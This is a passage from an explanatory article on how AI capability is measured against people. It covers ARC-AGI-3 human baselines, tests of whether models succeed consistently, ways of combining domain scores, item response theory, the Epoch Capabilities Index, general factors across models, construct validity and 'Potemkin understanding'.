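| 6 | 60 | 44% |
| 7 to 10 | Did not finish | 0% |

Humans can solve this level, and the baseline player scores 100%, but the average of all ten scores is 55%.

The example also shows that ARC-AGI-3's pass mark is above the median person's performance. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so player 4 did better than six of the other nine people. If only half of the players complete a level, someone who matches the median finisher does better than about three-quarters of all players. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels. It therefore outperformed more than half of the testers on those levels, and a much larger share where few people finished.

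The 48% may understate what people can do. Because the session had a fixed length and each solved game earned $5, players had a reason to abandon a difficult game and look for an easier one. ARC Prize excluded participants who did this with minimal effort, but the median unsuccessful attempt still lasted only 5.9 minutes. The 48% is also for the public games, which ARC Prize designed to be easier than the private ones it uses for official scores. From the paper's graphs, momom2 roughly estimated 40% to 80% for the average person.

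Two successes out of ten are weak evidence that a game is easy. Even if only one person in ten could solve it, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers would. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, raised the same problem with the previous version of the benchmark. ARC Prize's leaderboard listed a "human panel" at 100% because at least two people had at least partly solved each task. The average tester had solved about 53% of the tasks used for official scores, or fewer. An AI system that scored 60% would therefore have looked far worse than people, even though it had beaten the average tester.

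### Consistency

A person who can add two three-digit numbers today can normally do it again tomorrow. Evaluators can't assume this of an AI system, so they need to test for consistency separately. If a system has a probability *p* of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its probability of succeeding *k* times in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. For a system that succeeds 96% of the time:

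| Successes in a row | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 96% | 82% | 44% | 13% |

A system that gets each step right 96% of the time would fail more often than not at a 20-step office procedure where one mistake spoils the result.

Real attempts are rarely fully independent. Suppose a system always gets the same 4% of questions wrong. It also scores 96%, but its chance of answering a randomly chosen question correctly five times in a row is still 96%. Users could learn to avoid this system's weak points, which they couldn't do if it failed at random. Repeating each question, as NIST did, shows whether failures are consistent or random.

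Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this with tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The Google researchers wrote questions that at least one of several recent models had failed at least once. They also required that the task be easy to explain, need no expertise, and make a failure look absurd. They then expanded each question into a family of four by changing details such as the names or the layout of the picture, but not the kind of problem.

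Four people tried each original question without a calculator or internet access, and the researchers dropped its family unless at least three of them solved it. After a further check for ambiguous wording and wrong answers, 136 families remained, with 544 questions in total, 316 of which included images.

The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The researchers ran each question six times and calculated the share of possible sets of four attempts that were all correct. If five of the six attempts were correct, 5 of the 15 possible sets contain only correct answers, so the model scores 33% for that question. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores.

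These are the results for five of the 18 models:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Kelly and colleagues use "ceiling" for what a model can do at least once and "floor" for what it does every time. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the ceiling and hide the floor, which people need to know if they want to rely on a model.

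With a 97.8% success rate per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded 16 times in a row only 70% of the time if its attempts had been independent. It actually did so 92.4% of the time because its failures were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

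This weakens the conclusion that models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. One success in 16 tries is a very low standard for ability, especially since a success on any of the four variants counts for the whole family. If a model fails one variant six times out of six, it may well be unable to do that variant. The distinction between ceiling and floor is still useful, but some of the gap is due to missing ability rather than inconsistency.

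The results also don't show that models are less consistent than people. On the original questions in the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time on a single try, which is lower than the best models' scores on the full exam. Nobody asked the same people to repeat a question or try its variants. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because errors are concentrated among some people and some questions, but a fair comparison would need to measure it. The researchers also selected questions that a model had gotten wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks.

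People and models found different things difficult. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Across all candidate questions, people were most accurate on the visual ones (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%). More time to reason did little to improve the models' vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score for 16 successes in a row rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

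### Answering as people do

Percentiles and success rates require an answer key, but many everyday questions have none, such as how much blame each of two drivers deserves for an accident. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether AI models answer such questions the way people do, which is another possible meaning of "human level".

They collected 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly on common sense about physical events, causes, language and other people's minds. With help from an AI agent, they converted each experiment into a standard file format, and a researcher checked it against the original. The same file can produce a web page for human participants and a prompt for a model, so both receive closely matched instructions, pictures and answer options. They ran fifty models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, through each experiment ten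 times.

The main measure, R², is the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's average answers, so it runs from 0 to 1. As a reference, the researchers repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves and compared the halves.

| Type of experiment | Best model's R² with people | R² between people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
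| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Wu and colleagues also compared the full spread of answers, because a model that rated everyone's blame exactly 20 points too high would still have an R² of 1. The models again differed from people more than people differed from one another. Larger models matched people better, but over the two years the improvement was much slower than on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

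The researchers tested whether poor data or faulty conversion could explain the gap. They repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers had an R² of 0.84 with the original ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's R² on the same experiments was 0.62.

The models might also have differed from people because they were better at the tasks. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. In those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily have been chance. Gemini's answers tended to resemble people's more closely in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs, which counts against this explanation. But 11 experiments are too few to settle the question for the other 247, many of which ask for judgements that can't be marked right or wrong.

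## Combining many abilities into one score

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in their ten domains as a percentage of full marks: 90 for general knowledge, 100 for reading and writing, 100 for mathematics, 70 for on-the-spot reasoning, 40 for working memory, 0 for storing long-term memories, 40 for retrieving them, 40 for vision, 60 for hearing and 30 for speed. Common ways of combining these ten numbers give overall scores from 0 to 57.

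### Four ways to combine ten scores

- The mean is the total divided by ten, which is 57.
- The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores in order of size. These are 40 and 60, so the median is 50.
- The minimum is the lowest score, 0.
- The geometric mean is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. It is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

The mean lets strong abilities compensate for weak ones. A ten-point gain raises it by the same amount in any domain, whether the system was already strong there or could hardly do anything. Using the minimum assumes the opposite, that a system is only as general as its weakest ability. The geometric mean gives some credit for strengths, but it depends on proportions, so an improvement from 10 to 20 counts as much as one from 40 to 80, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. The median fits neither view well because it gives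 a level that about half the domains reach and ignores how bad the others are.

Two hypothetical systems show how much the choice matters. One is GPT-5 with a modest ability to store memories, and the other scores 50 in every domain.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30 for memory storage | 50 in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57 | 60 | 50 |
| Median | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 | 50 |
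| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 | 50 |

GPT-5 scores higher than the evenly mediocre system on the mean, but far lower on the minimum and the geometric mean. Giving GPT-5 a little memory raises its mean by 3 points and its geometric mean by 54.

The choice of rule matters less for deciding whether a system is an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires 100%. No domain can score above 100, so a mean, geometric mean or minimum of 100 requires full marks in all ten domains, though a median of 100 requires them in only six. The rules give different scores to systems that fall short, so the choice affects claims such as "GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI".

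### Fourati's stricter score

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the mean because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs memories that last. He therefore wants a score that rewards adequate ability in every domain, and builds it from the generalised mean:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with ordinary means of 58% and 27%. (His mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.) Both models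 look much less general, but the proportional improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks larger.

The formula doesn't work for scores of zero when p is negative, because it would require dividing by zero. Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth of full marks, so his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16%, not 0%. If he had used 1% of full marks instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39% and the final score about 36%, even though no existing test of memory could distinguish 1% from one-millionth.

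A strict rule also makes the score depend heavily on how finely the list divides abilities. When Fourati uses a weighted geometric mean within each domain as well, GPT-5's 70% for reasoning falls to 19% and its 60% for hearing falls to almost zero, because the model scored zero on at least one narrower ability in each. By the same method, an educated adult who could not keep a beat but had full marks for everything else in hearing would score about 25% for the domain.

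Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves and an average over ten domains have no common unit and need not match.

### The case for publishing a profile

Fourati concedes that no single number can capture general intelligence. DeepMind's protocol avoids the problem by reporting a cognitive profile, with a separate result for each faculty.

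A profile shows which abilities have changed. The total rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, but the gains were uneven. Vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, accounted for 10 of the 30 extra points, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed added none. A school looking for a tutor that remembers its pupils would learn more from the memory storage score, which stayed at zero, than from the total.

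Readers can also apply their own weights to a profile. If memory storage counted for 20% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. Readers need the ten domain results to calculate this, because they can't recover them from the total.

Profiles are comparable only if the systems were given the same tests. Developers report results on different benchmarks, and evaluators drop saturated ones, so a model from 2020 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. To compare them, researchers use statistical methods that estimate test difficulty and model ability together.

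### Item response theory

Psychologists face a similar problem when two groups of students sit different versions of an exam. Their usual solution is item response theory, which can be applied to AI by treating models as the test-takers. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that the method assumes an ability lies on a continuous scale that can't be observed directly, and uses a test-taker's answers to work out their position on that scale.

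*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a common version with two numbers for each item:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that the model answers the item correctly.
- θ, the Greek letter theta, is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance.
- a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises around that point.

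Zhou and colleagues fit the same S-shaped curve to their demand scales. They have a language model rate each item's difficulty, whereas item response theory estimates it from which models succeeded on the item.

Here are three invented items and the chances of two models with abilities of 0.5 and 1.5:

| Item | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
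| A | −1 | 1 | 82% | 92% |
| B | 1 | 3 | 18% | 82% |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 44% | 56% |

Items B and C are equally difficult, but B distinguishes much better between the models. Suppose a new model answers A and B correctly and C incorrectly. If its ability is 0.5, the probability of those answers is 0.82 × 0.18 × 0.56, or about 8%. If its ability is 1.5, the probability is 0.92 × 0.82 × 0.44, or about 33%. The answers are therefore about four times as likely at the higher ability. In practice, software searches all possible abilities for the one that makes the answers most likely.

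The difficulties are not known in advance either, so the software estimates them together with the abilities. An item is difficult if only strong models answer it correctly, and a model is strong if it answers difficult items correctly. Although these estimates depend on each other, only a narrow range of values fits the whole table of answers when there are many models and items. Some patterns need an extra assumption. For example, a model with a perfect record would get an infinite ability estimate, so *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* assumes that extreme abilities are rare.

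That study applied the method to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Within each benchmark, the items' discrimination varied roughly tenfold, so a plain percentage gives an uninformative item as much weight as a very informative one. Adding separate terms for lucky guesses and careless slips made little difference.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory needs each model's answer to each question, and developers often publish only the overall percentage. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore apply a similar curve to whole benchmarks:

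score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply and separate models only within a narrow range of capability. A wider spread of difficulty covers a wider range but, as *A benchmark is a sensor* points out, leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

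Models that took several benchmarks connect those that did not. Suppose there are two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and three models:

1. Model X took only the easy benchmark and scored 50%. If we set that benchmark's difficulty at 0, X's capability is also 0.
2. Model Y scored 88% on the easy benchmark, which corresponds to a capability of 2. It scored 27% on the hard one, which means that the hard benchmark's difficulty is 1 above Y's capability, or 3.
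3. Model Z took only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 1 above the difficulty, or 4.

Z is therefore 4 units ahead of X, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that Z would score 98% on the easy benchmark and X would score 5% on the hard one. But the comparison relies on Y. If Y had scored 95% on the easy benchmark, perhaps because its training data contained some of the answers, the estimates of Y's capability, the hard benchmark's difficulty and Z's capability would all have been about one unit higher.

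Real data have many such links, so one bad score does less damage. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of understanding sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, was 2.65. According to the formula, they should score about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they should score about 23% and 88%.

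Epoch AI, the research group behind most of this work, publishes and regularly updates the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, much as the Celsius scale puts water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100. A score of 150 is therefore not a percentage, and the index has no threshold for AGI. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, and a model needed results on at least four to receive a score.

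A single score for each model predicts its benchmark results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula of Ho and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors were systematic. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted at repairing software and worse at GeoBench, which includes images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

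Other weaknesses come from the choice of data. Splitting a benchmark into two equally hard halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Very hard benchmarks may look harder than they are, because nearly every model scores close to zero, where the curve is almost flat. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate their models.

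### Putting people on the same scale

The index fits people badly, though it should fit them if it measured general capability in the everyday sense. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as the original ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. To fit both groups, a single scale would have to rate GPQA as harder than the puzzles for people and easier for models.

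*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rates every test-taker on four abilities. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks most closely related to it: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). The test-takers included nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. The four-ability version predicted omitted scores much better than the one-ability version.

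In late August 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models were ahead of every human group on the science scale and about level with a "skilled generalist" on agentic work. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. The science result is less impressive than it sounds, because every model since 2023 had also beaten all the human groups on that scale. The researchers think the science benchmarks mostly reward knowing facts from across a field, which is different from doing science.

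Only 6% of the possible scores were available, too few to determine a single answer by statistics alone. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, some human groups landed in different positions in four of the ten runs, and in those runs the best models still scored below the average person on abstract puzzles.

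The study also bears on Fourati's argument, since it tested whether strengths make up for weaknesses within a benchmark. They do in the version the researchers kept. A version in which each benchmark required all its abilities at once failed to reach a stable answer, and a compromise between the two made worse predictions. This suggests that compensation reasonably describes how models score on existing benchmarks. It may not hold for real jobs, where lacking a single ability can mean failing the whole job.

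### A general factor across models

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

This resembles Spearman's discovery about schoolchildren, and researchers have applied his method, factor analysis, to AI models, with varied results. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor that accounted for 66% of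 the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in typical studies of people. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reported 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

A set of models can have a strong general factor even if none of them is generally intelligent. Factor analysis picks up only differences between models, so very weak models could have a general factor too, and an ability that all the models lack, such as storing memories, would not show up. An index based on these differences can rank models well and still leave out the most serious weakness they share.

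Researchers also disagree about what the factor represents. Ilić and Gignac suggest that some models may be generally more efficient than others at processing information and solving problems. But they call the factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence, because it could equally reflect achievement, the knowledge and skills a model picked up in training. Their tests can't settle this, because none involved spatial reasoning, short-term memory or speed, and the reasoning tests relied heavily on school mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests instead that popular benchmarks largely measure the same thing under different names.

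Model size is another possible explanation. Larger models usually do better at everything, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters. In his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. Size therefore leaves much of the correlation unexplained. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, could explain more, since two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text.

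Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points to shared training data and the passage of time as reasons that scores on different tests correlate. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and newer ones tend to be better at everything. Suppose two models from 2022 score 20 and 30 on a history test and 30 and 20 on a coding test, and two from 2025 score 80 and 90 on history and 90 and 80 on coding. Within each year, the model that is better at history is worse at coding, but across all four models the correlation between the two tests is 0.95.

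When Krakauer divided models by release date, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation up to March 2024 and 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. The drop would fit a split between models that are good at long reasoning and models that know a lot. But there were eight models in the first period and four in the second, far too few to establish a trend.

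Newer models have mostly been larger and trained with more compute and data, so records of past models can't cleanly separate the effects of these factors. A better test would be to train many models with the same amount of compute on different mixtures of text, and see whether their scores on different abilities still rose and fell together.

### The structured capabilities model

Kearns tries to account for size within the statistical model itself by combining two earlier approaches. Factor models allow for errors specific to each test but ignore size, so an apparent ability may simply reflect the number of parameters. Scaling laws are formulas that predict performance from size or compute, but they do not allow for test-specific errors. A recent kind, called observational scaling laws, summarises a model's scores as a few weighted sums and treats those as its capabilities, without allowing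 for the quirks of individual tests, such as confusing instructions.

The structured capabilities model has two steps:

capability = w × log(n) + u

adjusted score = (loading₁ × capability₁) + (loading₂ × capability₂) + … + e

Here n is the number of parameters, and w is how quickly a capability grows with size. The term u is the part of the capability that size does not explain, so two models of the same size can still differ, perhaps because one had better training data. Each loading is the weight of one capability in a particular test, and e is the error specific to that test. Kearns adjusts the scores beforehand to allow for guessing and to straighten the S-shaped curve.

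On the 19 tasks, an ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns regards the dominant factor as a stand-in for model size. When he adjusted the scores but left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the adjustment seems to have broken up the dominant factor, not the size term. The new factors were also still related to size.

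To test predictions, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how performance on it depended on those capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. This imitates forecasting how well stronger models will do.

| Method | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
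| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that estimate capabilities were far more accurate than size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant. About 70% of that difference came from a single task, working out when someone could have visited a place. Without that task, the average errors would have been 0.89 and 0.99. All 19 tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, so whichever task was held out closely resembled some of the others. Performance on a test of something quite different, such as remembering a client from one week to the next, would be much harder to predict.

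## Whether a test measures the ability it names

Statistical methods can combine many scores into an estimate of ability, but they can't establish that a test called "reasoning" measures reasoning. Such a test may mostly reward careful reading, knowledge, or practice with multiple-choice questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that users care about a mathematics benchmark only as evidence of whether the system can do mathematics, because they may want it to file their taxes or teach their children.

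Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it names. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or shyness. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to AI by asking how much evidence a benchmark score provides for a claim about an ability. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test. Thirty addition problems may be a valid test of whether a child can add, but not of whether the child has a talent for mathematics.

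### The parts of construct validity

Nobody can compare a score with the ability itself, so psychologists look for several kinds of indirect evidence that a test measures it. The table applies four of them to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and use that to predict what they will do.

| Part | Question | Applied to theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Content coverage | Do the tasks cover every important side of the ability? | Do they include intentions and emotions as well as false beliefs? |
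| Agreement (convergent validity) | Do other tests of the same ability give similar results? | Do systems that do well on short stories also do well on long conversations? |
| Separation (discriminant validity) | Do tests of different abilities give different results? | Does the score reflect more than skill at reading? |
| Prediction (predictive validity) | Does the score predict performance outside the test? | Can a high scorer anticipate what a misinformed customer will do? |

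The question about Sally's marble covers only one kind of mistaken belief. *CogToM* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for having less variety than psychologists' research, and offers more than 8,000 items of 46 types.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small open models on four theory-of-mind benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B came first on two of them by a wide margin, and Llama-3.1-8B came first on the other two by a narrow one. Three models are too few to calculate a useful correlation, but which model appears to have the best theory of mind depends on the benchmark. Either some of the tests are poor, or the term "theory of mind" covers several abilities.

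Any test that uses long stories has trouble isolating the ability it is meant to measure, because a model may fail only because it lost track of the plot. Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to test such incidental skills separately. Here, that would mean asking plain factual questions about the same story.

One of the benchmarks Saxena and colleagues used, SimpleToM, has three questions about each story: what a character knows or believes, what the character will do, and whether the behaviour is reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the first kind correctly but only 28.9% of the second, which is worse than guessing because each question had two options. Its average over all three kinds was 51.5%, which is far from its score on any of them. An evaluator who had asked only the first kind would have credited the model with an almost perfect theory of mind.

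Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. The model could therefore make some of these predictions correctly, but only when reminded. A user who wants the model to anticipate a customer's mistake may not know that it needs a reminder.

### Agreement and separation across 48 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for agreement and separation on a much larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, and dropped eight that barely distinguished the models or ranked them unreliably. They grouped the other 48 by the concept each was supposed to measure. If the groups were sound, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

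Except for summarisation, the capability benchmarks agreed with benchmarks in other groups about as well as with those in their own. The researchers also tried to predict the models' answers to individual questions, first assuming a single ability behind each pair of benchmarks and then assuming two. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, allowing two abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

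Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a format affected their agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. The formats were multiple choice, free text with one accepted answer, and free text graded by a language model. Format effects are one reason Burnell and colleagues want several tasks of different designs for every faculty.

A developer can't use these rankings as evidence that its reasoning benchmark measures reasoning in particular. But the results don't establish that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in AI models. The general factor across models raises the correlations between benchmarks of every kind, and Desai and colleagues did not remove it before comparing the groups.

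### Why a human test can lose its meaning

Human tests rely on abilities that go together in people but may not in machines. Test designers also write questions to catch the mistakes they know people make, but a machine may make different ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a simple case from personality testing, in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. A psychologist can learn something from a person who agrees that they are talkative, but little from a test-taker who also agrees that they are quiet.

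The argument over whether language models have theory of mind began when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests for children. Critics replied that the tests and their answers were common in the training data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), passing such a human test does not establish that a model has a robust and general theory of mind, so evaluators may need different tests.

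Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the general problem exactly. They treat a person's interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that answers yes or no to every possible case. The correct interpretation is *f\**, and the set *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people have in practice. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions, *S*, for which the following holds:

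If *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

In other words, no person can answer all the keystone questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Suppose that people misunderstand haiku, which have lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, in only two ways:

| Is it a haiku? | Correct rule | "Any three lines" | "5, 8 and 5 syllables" | "Any poem about a frog" |
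|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rain poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The second question is a keystone for these people because only someone with the correct rule answers "no". But a machine might follow the frog rule, which no person would think of. It would also answer "no" to the second question but get the first one wrong. A keystone for people is a valid test for machines if they interpret concepts in the same ways as people, and nobody can assume that they do.

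Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers a keystone correctly without interpreting the concept correctly. The name comes from the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A test can still be useful in these cases, because a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. But we can no longer infer from the score that the model can use the concept elsewhere, which is usually the reason for giving the exam.

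### The Potemkin experiments

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model had given a correct definition, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept:

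| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a poem so that it becomes a haiku | 40% |

The paper gives the first figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions, so that guessing scores 1. On the generation task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%. Lengthening the keystone to require correct classifications as well as a definition helped only modestly.

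A second experiment tested whether the models had odd but stable ideas or contradicted themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. In a third experiment, models that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and then graded the answers. To catch models that approve of everything, the researchers also had them write slightly wrong answers. The models rejected their own answers or accepted the deliberately wrong ones 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this rate as a minimum, since a model can also fail to notice its own mistake.

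The study's main weakness is that it didn't test people. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that other people can give examples of a concept they can't define. Mancoridis and colleagues offer individual failures that they think no competent person would produce, but these examples don't show how often people would fail. Many people who know what a Shakespearean sonnet is would write a bad one. The post still says that people would probably fail less often than the models did.

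The experiments have a validity problem of their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself more than almost any other model in the second experiment but had the lowest error rate in the third. Gemini 2.0 Flash did well in the second and worst in the third. If both experiments measured lack of understanding, their results should have agreed more closely.

The argument about keystones holds despite these objections, because it requires only that machines sometimes fail in ways people don't. Separate evidence supports this. For example, some models in *CogBattery* repeated nine digits more reliably than they reversed three.

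### Tests of newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the second experiment to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models rejected their own examples about 6% of the time and misjudged their own non-examples about 17% of the time. Some other tasks were much harder. In one, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. A low score doesn't show which step went wrong, since the model may have rewritten the question badly and then answered it well.

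A high consistency score doesn't prove understanding either, because a model that consistently applies a wrong idea will also score high. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical errors that doctors had confirmed, and found that the more consistent models repeated more of them.

Other researchers have found similar gaps between related tasks:

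- *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared judging whether an answer is acceptable with listing the acceptable answers. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model judged 93% to 96% correctly, but listing was 26 points worse for GPT-5.1 and 8 points worse for Opus. Both had their reasoning modes switched off, which may have widened the gap.
- *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) asked models to explain how a piece of news should affect a forecast and then to make the forecast. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both explained the effect correctly and improved the forecast in 75% of cases. Larger models gave far better explanations, but even the largest sometimes failed to act on them.

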